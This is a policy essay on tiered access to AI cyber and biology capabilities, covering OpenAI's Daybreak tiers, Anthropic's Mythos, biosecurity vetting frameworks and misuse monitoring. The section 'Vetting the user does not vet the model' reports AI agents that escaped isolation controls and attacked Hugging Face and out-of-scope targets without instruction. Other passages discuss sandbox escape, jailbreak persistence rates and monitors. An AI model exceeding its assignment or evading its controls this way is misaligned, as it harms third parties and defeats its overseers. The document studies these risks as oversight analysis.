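| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Identity check; invitation for more permissive models | Defensive work with fewer refusals | No data theft, malware or unauthorized testing |
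| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Further proof of being a defender | Analyse compiled programs, with fewer refusals | Possible limits on zero data retention and third-party platforms |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, May | Vetting and approval | Write exploits for known flaws in a test environment | Login that resists phishing |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Stronger verification; defenders of critical infrastructure first | Penetration testing, including live targets | Login that resists phishing, agreed scope, misuse monitoring |
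| Daybreak Blue, August | Identity check and approval | Find flaws, analyse malware, check patches | Monitoring, approved uses, legal statements; hardware keys for individuals from September |
| Daybreak Red, August | Approval for advanced work | Build exploit chains, simulate attacks | As for Blue |
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities, September | Selection by OpenAI | Advanced security work with OpenAI's strongest model | Extra monitoring that can stop the model |

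### Astra and the small group of testers

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, and a model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. During testing, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath. It also solved every task on a public exploit benchmark. Because the model might have seen those tasks in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on the new set, Astra used two previously unknown flaws.

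OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that only a small group of "alpha testers" could initially use Astra for advanced security work, followed by Daybreak Blue members. The post doesn't say how the testers would be chosen, though Fortune (2026) describes them as a handful of partners. Everyone else would get a version that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face even stricter refusals. OpenAI expected these safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted.

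The general model had a much wider release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of Daybreak organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it "in the coming days". Daybreak members got the ordinary version only a few days early, so any lasting advantage for defenders would have to come from looser safeguards.

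### Who should decide who defends

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted access to depend on objective criteria that software could increasingly apply, rather than on case-by-case choices by its staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals its Mythos rival designed for cybersecurity pros* interpreted this as an attempt to present Mythos's limited access as a disadvantage.

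OpenAI has a good case for its position. Far more organizations need defending than one company can assess by hand, and a company that picks them is likely to know the large ones best. Withholding a model from defenders also does little good if attackers already have models that are capable enough. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. The criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organizations in 2025 is a counterexample,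 though one case doesn't show how common such attackers are.

Anthropic preferred tighter control and a slower release. Jaya Baloo, security chief at the firm Aisle, opposes such restrictions but gave one of the clearest arguments for them. Asked for the best case in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), she replied that a capable model compresses years of expertise into something anyone can use. Elite state hackers already have that expertise, so the danger is how many other people could acquire it. Restrictions won't stop the most determined of them, but they can make access harder and delay it. Anthropic wanted a few dozen organizations to use that time to repair software that everyone shares. A small program also has fewer accounts to steal, although outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on its first day.

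Baloo thinks the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders lack time, staff and tools, and attackers don't have to wait for procurement approval. She compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. She wants policymakers to ask whether the total benefit to defence exceeds the advantage to attackers, as the US government does when deciding whether to disclose a software flaw it has discovered or keep it secret for its own use.

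The answer depends on how far a model is ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere. If a criminal can download something nearly as good, limiting access to a short list of users mostly keeps out defenders. If nothing comparable is available, a delay of several months gives defenders time to make repairs that would otherwise come too late. OpenAI's decisions fit this reasoning better than its statement of principle does. It gave GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access to a broad group of defenders, limited the first release of GPT-5.5-Cyber to people protecting critical infrastructure, and chose the testers for Astra's full abilities itself. Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its restrictions in October by letting individual researchers apply for Mythos. The two companies now disagree more about how soon to lift restrictions than about whether to impose them.

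Both companies also have a commercial interest in the answer. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so admitting as many defenders as possible also brings in customers. At a panel in June, several speakers argued that neither company should decide alone. Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", modelled on the one the industry developed in the 1990s for disclosing software flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) also describes an executive order, issued that week, requiring a 30-day government review before developers share new models with trusted partners. Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE thought 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare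 defenders for them.

### A screening example

The following numbers are assumed, to show how screening works when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 20 are malicious. An identity check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones.

The check rejects 18 of the 20 malicious applicants and 499 of the 9,980 honest ones. That leaves 2 malicious people among 9,483 members, or about 1 in 4,700, compared with 1 in 500 applicants. But the check turns away about 28 honest people for every malicious one. It wrongly rejects only 5% of honest applicants, but there are about 500 times as many of them as malicious ones.

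If OpenAI tightened the check so that it stopped 95% of malicious applicants but wrongly rejected 10% of honest ones, it would keep out one more malicious person and another 499 defenders. That would be a poor trade for a tool that helps people analyse malware. It might be worthwhile for a model that can break into well-protected systems, because one successful attacker could do more damage than 499 defenders could prevent. This is a reason to have several tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous models.

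A wrongly excluded defender can lose time in an emergency. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, tried to investigate a break-in of its servers with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards misclassified its work as an attempted attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and the company used open-weight models instead. A classifier caused that error, not an identity check. Still, a program like Daybreak exists largely to prevent such errors, and it can do so only for defenders who have joined before they need help.

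Repeated applications also weaken the check. If each rejected attacker could apply five times, with a 10% chance each time, about 8 of the 20 would eventually get in. The real number should be lower because a good provider will recognize a face or document it has already rejected, but professional criminals can also buy better documents. Even a perfect identity check would only establish who someone is, so an attacker with a clean record and a real passport could pass it. Such an attacker may also worry little about signing a legal statement if no court is likely to reach them.

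Thieves could also take over honest members' accounts. If they took over one in a thousand of these 9,481 accounts each year, about nine stolen accounts would be in use, more than four times the number of malicious applicants who were admitted. For this reason, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief cannot copy by tricking someone into typing a password. A key doesn't help if malware on the member's computer takes over a session after login.

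Insiders who misuse their access are even harder to catch, because they are who they claim to be. A consultancy may have hundreds of employees working under one approval, and any of them could use the model on a system outside the job. The employer is best placed to notice, if it checks the model's work against a list of authorized targets.

### Vetting the user does not vet the model

An honest customer can also cause harm if the model does something the customer never asked for. Security models often run as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published in October, says the company had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full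 abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The people running the test were OpenAI staff, who would have passed any identity check.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in a pre-release version of Astra, which it tested in full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In some runs Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, and it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

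OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. It called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows people's intentions.

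Both results could be right. OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, which also require skill. Sol may have started attacks that it could not finish. Astra may also have learned to avoid situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident without learning to stay within its assignment everywhere. OpenAI's perfect score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a new setting, and a stronger model can do more damage even if it misbehaves less often.

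The institute ran its test with the model's classifiers off. Blue also removes those classifiers for approved users, so the test was closer to what a Daybreak member gets than to what the public gets. Trusted customers could therefore face more risk from the model itself than the public does. The institute's result does not directly apply to normal use, however, because OpenAI has added other protections to Astra, including automated monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop it. In August, Daybreak's rules for users were stricter about accounts than about agents. Individuals had to adopt hardware keys, but OpenAI only encouraged customers to turn on auto-review, a feature that examines an agent's riskier actions before they happen.

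### Measured against differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Ee, Covino and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already provided a framework for judging programs like this one. It proposes "differential access", or distributing AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It describes three increasingly strict approaches. "Promote Access", for lower-risk capabilities, makes tools widely available and encourages defenders to adopt them. "Manage Access" varies what people can do according to who they are. "Deny by Default", for the most dangerous capabilities, limits access to selected defenders. Even then, defenders should get access early enough to prepare for attackers who obtain similar capabilities. The choice of approach depends on what the model can do, and on each defender's role and ability to use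 it well.

OpenAI's program broadly follows this pattern. The company promotes access by offering free security scanning to open-source projects, manages it through Blue and Red, and denied access to Astra's advanced abilities by default. The restrictions also match the risk fairly closely, since the model that completes 95% of advanced requests is in the tier for the most specialized work.

The program does less well at assessing the defender's role, because an identity document doesn't show whether someone protects a hospital or a personal website. Glasswing's original criterion, whether an organization maintains critical software, is closer to what Ee and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI used a similar criterion when it limited the first release of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, but Daybreak is open to approved individuals and organizations generally.

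The program also gives some defenders priority over others. Ordinary members could keep using GPT-5.6-Cyber but had to wait for Astra's advanced abilities, which the alpha testers were already using. It is harder to judge whether defenders as a whole gain more than attackers. In its launch posts, OpenAI reports how often its models comply, but not how many applicants it rejects, how many accounts it bans or how quickly it notices misuse. Outsiders could use the missing figures in place of the assumptions in the screening example.

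### The October blueprint and the smaller defenders

In its blueprint for governments, published on October 21, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive tools become widely available. It asks governments to help get the technology to defenders during this period. OpenAI also wants the law to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers of the strongest models, inference providers (companies that host and run models), deployers (companies that offer models or AI applications to the public) and users.

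The duty on hosts could close a gap that OpenAI acknowledged in April. When a customer uses a model through another company's platform, that company may know the customer, but OpenAI sees little. If the law bound only developers, people who wanted to misuse a model could look for the host with the weakest checks, including one that runs an open-weight model without its developer's involvement. Much would depend on the law's wording, because a host can secure its machines against intruders and still sell access to anyone who pays. The proposal is compatible with OpenAI's objection to selecting defenders centrally, since governments would set security requirements without having to make that choice.

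Such rules don't ensure that small organizations can use the tools. Baloo argues that restrictions widen the gap between large and small defenders, because a bank with a big security team can make up for a missing tool and a town council can't. Garg pointed out at the June panel that someone also has to confirm, rank and patch a model's findings, and that many organizations have no one to do this. Wider access can even add to this work. Baloo cites the maintainer of cURL, a small data-transfer program that much other software depends on, who had announced a month's break from reviewing vulnerability reports after AI tools flooded open-source projects with them.

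OpenAI wants to reach smaller defenders partly through a partner program, in which approved security companies use the models on behalf of their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the partner. A water utility can then have its systems tested without going through vetting or hiring specialists, though it has to pay the partner and trust it. This suits organizations that could not run such a model safely anyway. OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), called this democratizing cyber defence, and TechInformed observes that it also moves the risk of poor oversight onto the partners. These firms often have remote control of many customers' machines, so an attacker who takes over one firm may reach every hospital or school it serves.

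OpenAI's *Daybreak* page also advertises $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Small organizations that come to rely on the tools may be unable to afford them when the subsidy ends. In Patch the Planet, a separate project with the security firm Trail of Bits, expert reviewers check the model's findings and develop fixes before maintainers look at them. By November the project had produced 1,885 findings across 65 projects, and maintainers had accepted 458 patches, or about one for every four findings, compared with roughly one for every 14 vulnerabilities in Glasswing. The two programs count differently, and many of the 1,885 findings may turn out not to be real flaws, but expert review is probably a good use of money where maintainers are short of time.

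Smaller countries have fewer alternatives. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* lists the governments OpenAI was working with on cyber testing and standards in June: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Absence from the list does not bar a country's defenders from applying to Daybreak, but their government has less say over the safeguards and knows less in advance about what a new model can do. The US government could also end access that OpenAI has already approved. In June, a US export order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's strongest models, and a similar order against OpenAI would shut out foreign defenders however carefully the company had checked their identities.

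## Biological AI tools: access for validated researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI can tighten or loosen access to their models because they control where the models run. Many AI tools that biologists use are free to download, so nobody can control access to them this way. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organization. They define a biological AI tool as one that learns from biological data and produces predictions, insights or designs related to biology. Some of these tools predict a protein's shape, and others design new proteins or forecast how a mutation will change a virus. A vaccine developer might use one to learn how readily a new virus spreads among people, and a malicious user might use the same tool to help design a more harmful variant. Carter and Butchello stress that many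 biological tools add little to this risk and need no restrictions.

Biological AI tools are usually narrower than chatbots like Claude, which handle almost any subject. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading chatbot, but many biological tools are small enough for a university laboratory to build. Their makers often publish everything, because biologists value openness and most journals require it. Running the tools is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that, in just under four weeks, Claude sped up more than 30 open-source models for predicting and designing biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average. Anthropic published the improved code. In an earlier experiment, Claude had designed proteins by operating such tools, so the two kinds of AI are increasingly used together.

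Dangerous outputs are also harder to recognize. A chatbot answers in words, which a classifier can check, but a design tool may return only a long string of letters that represents a protein or a stretch of DNA. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) explains that software can compare the string with known pathogens but will miss a design that resembles none of them. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would be toxic or cause disease. The paper concludes that a provider should also consider whether it trusts the person who requested the design.

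### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. Three things can raise a tool's level: training on new experimental data that isn't publicly available, the ability to produce working designs very different from anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many kinds of organism. A proper assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need. Few developers have access to the expertise for this, so the framework includes misuse scenarios and examples that they can compare with their own tools.

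| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
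| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Hosting a tool lowers the entry requirement by one level, because the host keeps control of the safeguards and can monitor use. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that even counting a user's queries could reveal unusual use.

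Amina, an imaginary researcher, develops gene therapies at a four-year-old institute in Kampala. Under this system, she can download a level 1 tool without giving her name. She can also use a hosted level 2 tool without any checks. If she wants the weights, the developer first checks her email address or phone number and her affiliation. An institutional email address would normally be enough. If the developer has never heard of her institute, it can look at the institute's website or ask her to explain what she does there. The licence then lets her share the model only with people who meet the same conditions.

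She most needs the level 3 tool in the table, because some patients are immune to the virus that carries her therapy. She can use a hosted version after the same checks as before. To download it, she has to prove her identity more firmly, by video call or with a government document, and show that she belongs to the scientific community, for example through publications or conference talks. She also has to explain why she wants the tool and complete a training module on misuse, if one exists. Under the licence, she can't share the model with anyone.

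To use the full level 4 model, she would need a specific project that requires it. The developer would check her grant documents, look for institutional oversight and perhaps call a colleague who knows the project. Her gene therapy work doesn't require a model of dangerous pathogens, so the developer should turn her down even though she is an honest scientist with a good record.

Carter and Butchello took these checks from companies that make DNA to order, which have long had to decide which customers may buy risky sequences. Those companies often also ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. The framework is more lenient because an AI tool supplies only a design, which someone still has to turn into physical material.

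If Amina obtained a level 3 or 4 model, only her promise would stop her from sharing it. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that developers could let researchers work with the weights on protected machines that block downloads. They also doubt that every laboratory could keep up the checks. Registering users of a level 2 tool is simple, but a university group may lose the one person who runs the system. The higher levels take much more work. Shared platforms could vet users for many developers.

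### Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues propose a three-layer scheme in which most of the vetting would be done by the researcher's own institution, which already hires, trains and supervises her. They model it on the system banks use against money laundering, in which they verify their customers and then monitor their transactions.

Under the first layer, Amina applies through her institute, which confirms her identity, role and purpose. The tool's host keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts, and can demand more of those institutions for riskier tools. It also rejects people on government sanctions lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. This layer is meant to keep out anonymous users and people with no legitimate connection to research. If the host doesn't accept Amina's institute, a better-known one can sponsor her, but it must then oversee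 her work and may lose standing if she misuses the tool.

The second layer checks whether approved users are doing the work they declared. Software compares each output with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a person reviews any matches. A researcher working on an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble parts of the virus, so the reviewer lets the work continue. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria produces the same sequences, the reviewer investigates further. This is more useful than blocking every match, though it still misses dangerous designs that don't resemble anything known.

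Some misuse consists of many small steps that look harmless one at a time. The third layer therefore monitors each user's behaviour over months for repeated matches, unusual access patterns or a drift away from the declared project. It could also reveal that someone has taken over an honest researcher's account. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

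An insider whose declared research closely resembles the harmful work could get past all three layers. A vaccine researcher, for example, could give a good explanation for most matches, and Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect. They also accept that a government could set up a front institution to gain access. Their largest concession is that the scheme fails for any tool that people can download and run themselves, which includes many tools in biology.

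The main punishment is loss of access. Hosts would share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that a banned user couldn't move to another host. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for its entire staff. That gives institutions a strong reason to vet carefully, but it may also discourage them from reporting problems they find, since a report could count against them.

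### Biosecurity Data Levels

If tools are too widespread to control, governments could restrict the data that would make future tools more dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on such data at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the safety of early genetic engineering.

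The case for the proposal rests partly on two models whose developers left out virus data during training. The protein model ESM3 became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks when trained without viral proteins, and the genome model Evo 2 did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of the people who proposed the data levels later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing kind of data and recovered part of the ability. Leaving out data clearly limits what a model can do, but anyone who can get the data can undo the exclusion.

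| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Condition for access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | None | Monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, detection of unusual use |
| 2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
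| 3 | Traits of virus families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use | Secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening before access | Secure research environment with stricter identity checks |

The rules would apply only to newly created data, and everything already public would stay public. The benefit therefore depends on how much more useful future data will be for designing pathogens than the data developers can already download. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest danger from data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because biology is too complicated for a model to work out the connection from genes alone. They admit that this is an assumption. Some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce and spread from sequences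 alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels will need revision.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules specifying which virus families, types of data and quantities belong in each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision to an independent body. The rules would also bind private companies, which many existing US research rules do not cover. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about a virus causing a serious outbreak.

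This proposal conflicts with Know Your Scientist, which relies on a university to vouch for its own researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues think universities and research funders are too close to the work to judge its risks objectively. Their view seems more persuasive for the most dangerous data, where a university has money and prestige at stake. For ordinary tools, vouching by the university seems better, because an independent board could never check every user and the university knows its staff best.

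### Secure research environments

For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where scientists can analyse data without taking it away. Health researchers already use them for medical records, in projects such as OpenSAFELY in England. This is the closest of the biology proposals to supervised use in a controlled place, although the place is usually a computer system rather than a room.

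Suppose Amina joins a vaccine project and needs level 3 data. She and her institute sign an agreement that limits her to the approved project. She logs in with two-factor authentication and sends her code to run on the data in an isolated system that accepts no incoming internet connections and logs each job. Before any result leaves, a reviewer checks it for private information and dangerous biological content, and may release only summary statistics. If she trains a model on high-hazard data, its weights must stay on the isolated system.

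The environment thus limits what users can take away, even if they shouldn't have passed vetting. It also makes outputs easier to review, because a reviewer who can't tell whether a sequence is dangerous can release a statistic instead. But if Amina needed the sequence itself to make a vaccine, a statistic wouldn't help her, and someone would still have to make the difficult judgment of whether the sequence was dangerous.

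Existing environments have mostly handled statistical studies, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that large AI training runs have different requirements. Such runs would need many specialized computers and probably a partnership with a large cloud company. The proposal also includes confidential computing, but keeping data hidden throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

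Two of the six case studies in the NTI framework involve even closer supervision. One US national laboratory combines AI design models with experiments that test and improve them. Outsiders can use the combined system only at the laboratory, under direct supervision. Another national laboratory group built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the United States, and no outsider may use it. When a government agency has a question, the group runs the model and presents the results in a series of briefings. This is very secure, but it works only because the group has few customers.

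### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Restrictions on AI in biology rest partly on the fear that a chatbot could teach an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus common in gene therapy) formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus from its known genetic code.

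The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

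Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the main comparison is very imprecise. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect for these models and users, but a modest effect remains possible.

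The trial is much weaker evidence about current models. GPT-5 arrived in the second half of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week, and there have been several generations since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* claims that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The trial is a reason to be careful with such claims, because the 2025 models also did well on written tests but helped novices little in the laboratory. However, better models may make fewer of the mistakes that held these novices back, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

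The trial is also weak evidence about access for validated researchers. It tested general chatbots rather than design tools, and its participants lacked those researchers' skills. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI may help a malicious expert far more than it helped these students. Vetting is designed to admit trained people, so anyone it admits by mistake could be unusually capable, which makes monitoring after admission more important. For novices, the difficulty of laboratory work was a strong barrier in 2025, since about 94% of participants failed with or without AI.

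Evidence from actual use is harder to assess. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found cases in which its systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons. Some people were sceptical of the claim.

### Open science, poorer countries and cost

Scientists need to check and build on each other's work, which is difficult if they can't see it. The group with the closed epidemic model found few journals willing to publish its results. Carter and Butchello reply that publishing a model doesn't make it usable, because many researchers lack the computers or expertise to run it. A hosted version with a simple interface could reach more of them, and platforms could still give reviewers the full model. This is a good answer for Amina when she only wants to use a tool, but a weaker one when she wants to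 take it apart or adapt it, because she then depends on what the host allows.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the most dangerous data were controlled, developers could publish more models openly, because malicious users would lack the data needed to make those models dangerous. This would preserve more of ordinary scientific practice than restricting the models would, but it depends on an untested assumption about which data make models dangerous.

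The checks could also shut out researchers in poorer countries, which may need new vaccines most urgently. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions. Several experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria to correct for this, and one wanted a person rather than automated checks to assess applicants. Another participant in the project called for free or low-cost access for all legitimate users. But flexible criteria give reviewers more room for prejudice and make it easier for a front institution to persuade them to grant access. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules so that like cases get the same treatment. Amina would probably do best under published criteria that a new institute can meet, with human review for cases that don't fit and a right of appeal.

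One expert interviewed by Carter and Butchello warned that foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. Another said that some researchers might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Feldman and colleagues think an unaffiliated individual has little reason to use a tool that could help design a pandemic virus, but even affiliated researchers may worry about identifying themselves if their field is politically sensitive.

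Feldman and colleagues expect little administrative burden, because researchers already need approval for laboratory work and would apply only once. They don't test this prediction, and past experience is discouraging. Bloomfield and colleagues report that US National Institutes of Health committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that applicants sometimes find the decisions arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and appeals. They also ask Congress to pay for a shared research environment so that small laboratories can comply. Without this funding, the cost would fall hardest on the university groups that build many of the tools.

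### Which programs are in use

Know Your Scientist and the Biosecurity Data Levels are proposals, and the NTI framework is voluntary guidance for developers. But parts of the same approach were already in use. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, and gives the weights to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to provide an institutional email address and accept its terms. Besides security, such rules often protect commercial interests or the rights of the people who supplied the data.

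In a case mainly about security, Microsoft researchers studied whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from the checks that DNA companies run on orders. They judged some of their data and tools too risky to publish, and in October 2025 Microsoft announced tiered access to this material, arranged with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization.

The AI companies have gone further with their own hosted models. OpenAI's most specialized is GPT-Rosalind, released in April 2026 to selected business customers. To qualify, an organization must work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Eligible organizations worldwide have been able to get access since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In May,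 OpenAI had also started Rosalind Biodefense. Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) reports that the program offered US federal agencies early access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays for selected governments and developers to use the model for work such as early warning systems and vaccines.

OpenAI also offers a less restricted version of its other services. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits this version to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. The company admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* resemble the checks for a level 4 tool under the NTI framework, since customers must describe themselves accurately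 and may pursue only approved uses. Giving false information is a breach of contract. Amina would not qualify for the less restricted service if her institute had no agreement with OpenAI, even if she met all the scientific conditions.

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to biologists. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers reacted angrily when the company released Fable 5 in June with classifiers that sent most biology questions to a weaker model. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the restrictions would stop people from asking about undergraduate coursework or their own health. Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology, even with improved classifiers.

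In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was building an access program for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By late November, vetted researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Biologists had no general way to apply until more than five months after the release of Fable 5, while many vetted security teams had been using Mythos models since the spring.

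These programs cover only models that the companies host. A user whom Anthropic or OpenAI rejects can still download many of the open design tools and run them without checks, though without a leading chatbot's help.

The most ambitious plan for tiered access to biological tools themselves comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development. CEPI is planning a Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform to help researchers at every stage, from tracking a new virus to submitting a vaccine for approval. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes stricter checks for riskier data and tools, and an automated agent that would watch for misuse. Carter also co-wrote the NTI framework, and the two plans are closely related.

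CEPI wants researchers worldwide to be able to use the platform, especially during an outbreak. At a workshop it held in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's Africa office, participants asked that decisions about which institutions to trust consider local circumstances and that the bodies overseeing those decisions be representative. Carter and Olsen wrote after the workshop that technical development was just beginning, so CEPI still has to decide how a new institute like Amina's would qualify.

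## Who keeps the records: data retention and misuse monitoring

Feldman and colleagues wanted hosts to follow each researcher's behaviour over months, which requires someone to keep a record of it. Many business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had zero-data-retention contracts, which bar the provider from keeping such a record. In 2026 each company looked for a way to monitor these customers without holding readable copies of their data, and both settled on software that searches records the customer keeps.

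### Misuse that one request does not reveal

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at a forbidden request. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The true figure may be lower, because near-copies of one prompt will often fail for the same reason, but safeguards that look strong against a single request can still be weak against persistence. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as one reason for keeping data, noting that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

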